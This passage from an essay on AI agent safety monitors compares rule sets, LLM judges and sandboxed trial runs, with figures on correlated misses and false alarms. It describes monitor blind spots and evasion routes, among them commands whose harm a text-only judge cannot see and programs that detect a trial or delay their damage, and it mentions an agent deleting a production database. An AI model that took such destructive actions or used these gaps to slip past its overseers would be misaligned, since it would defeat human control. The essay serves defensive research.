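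In about 50 rounds, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed both the code and the judge but then lowered the test score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. They were caught by measuring the result, which neither a rule nor a judge can do by reading the proposal. Measuring afterward would not prevent the harm from an action that can't be reversed, such as an agent's deletion of a database. Two other rejections look like false alarms, because the proposing model's instructions allowed three new examples per round while the code allowed only one. Wahi's paper is a field report on one family of models, without a controlled comparison, so it is better evidence for the reasoning than for the size of the benefit.

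When a rule's rejections are final, nobody can undo its false alarms. In the earlier AgentTrust tests, a strong judge did better on unfamiliar actions alone than when it could only make the rules' verdicts stricter. A rule's rejections should therefore be final only if it rarely blocks harmless actions. The narrow rule in the table meets that condition, even though about half of its alarms are false. It removes 1.7 misses on average and adds 10 false alarms, so it is worth adding if a miss is at least six times as bad as a false alarm.

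### Shared blind spots

All of this arithmetic assumes that the monitors' misses are independent. If they have a correlation of *φ*, the chance that both miss a dangerous action is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *φ*√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)].

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested how often monitors miss the same actions, using 560 dangerous actions. The AgentTrust rules missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% of the actions got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. When two judges each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected from independent errors. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 between the two judges' errors.

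If the judge in the million-action example were paired with an equally accurate monitor with that correlation, the two would miss nine dangerous actions, instead of the three expected if they were independent. They might also raise almost 8,000 false alarms. The second monitor would then add up to 500 false alarms for each extra dangerous action it caught, compared with six for the narrow rule.

This is good evidence for pairing a judge with a rule, with several qualifications. Yang had patched the rules using many of the same actions. On unfamiliar actions, where the rules missed 52.9%, the errors of the rules and the judges were only about halfway between independent and completely shared. No adversary was trying to find actions that would fool both. The advantage of rules over another judge also depends on how actions that a monitor sends to a person are counted. For every possible group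 of three judges, Yang totaled the actions that a fourth monitor caught and the three had missed. If sending an action to a person counts as a catch, the rules added 31 catches and a fourth judge added 21. If it counts as a miss, the rules added 86 and the judge 22. Given how the testers performed, the second count may well be more accurate.

Improving a rule set doesn't always improve the combined monitor. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that the groups of three judges had missed.

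Other learned monitors overlap less. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports results for pairs in which either monitor may block. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, each set to flag 1% of harmless requests, together flagged 1.8% and missed 108 of 344 harmful ones. With stricter thresholds that brought the pair back to 1%, they missed 163, compared with the 149 expected if their errors were independent. A second pair missed 190, almost exactly the number expected under independence. The first pair missed only 108 partly because it raised nearly twice as many false alarms, so any comparison of a combination with a single monitor has to hold the false-positive rate fixed.

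Models that write code also tend to fail on the same problems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of twelve models on 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

Rules and judges can also miss the same danger if both read only the text of a command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which is meant to delete old build files and rebuild a program. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, which might be a folder of temporary files in one project and the source code and its whole history in another.

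Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each with a safe twin that had the same request and command. With no monitor, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 69.6% with CARE and 62.7% with auto mode running on an OpenAI model. A stricter judge that read the whole dialogue reduced harm to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Combining these monitors would not have helped much, because none of them could distinguish the dangerous tasks from their safe twins.

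Their own system, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network access. Code records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it tried to make, and a judge compares that record with the user's request. Harm fell to 7.8%, and the judge blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. The fixed code only gathers facts for the judge, which makes the decision. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode, Anthropic similarly began giving the judge facts such as whether a repository was public, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

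A trial run shows only what a command does on that occasion, so a program that detects the trial or delays its damage could still get through. Neither of Wu and colleagues' tests included an adversary who tried this. The PocketOS deletion was much less subtle. In a sealed copy, it would have appeared as an attempt to connect to Railway, and the database would still have been there when the judge decided.
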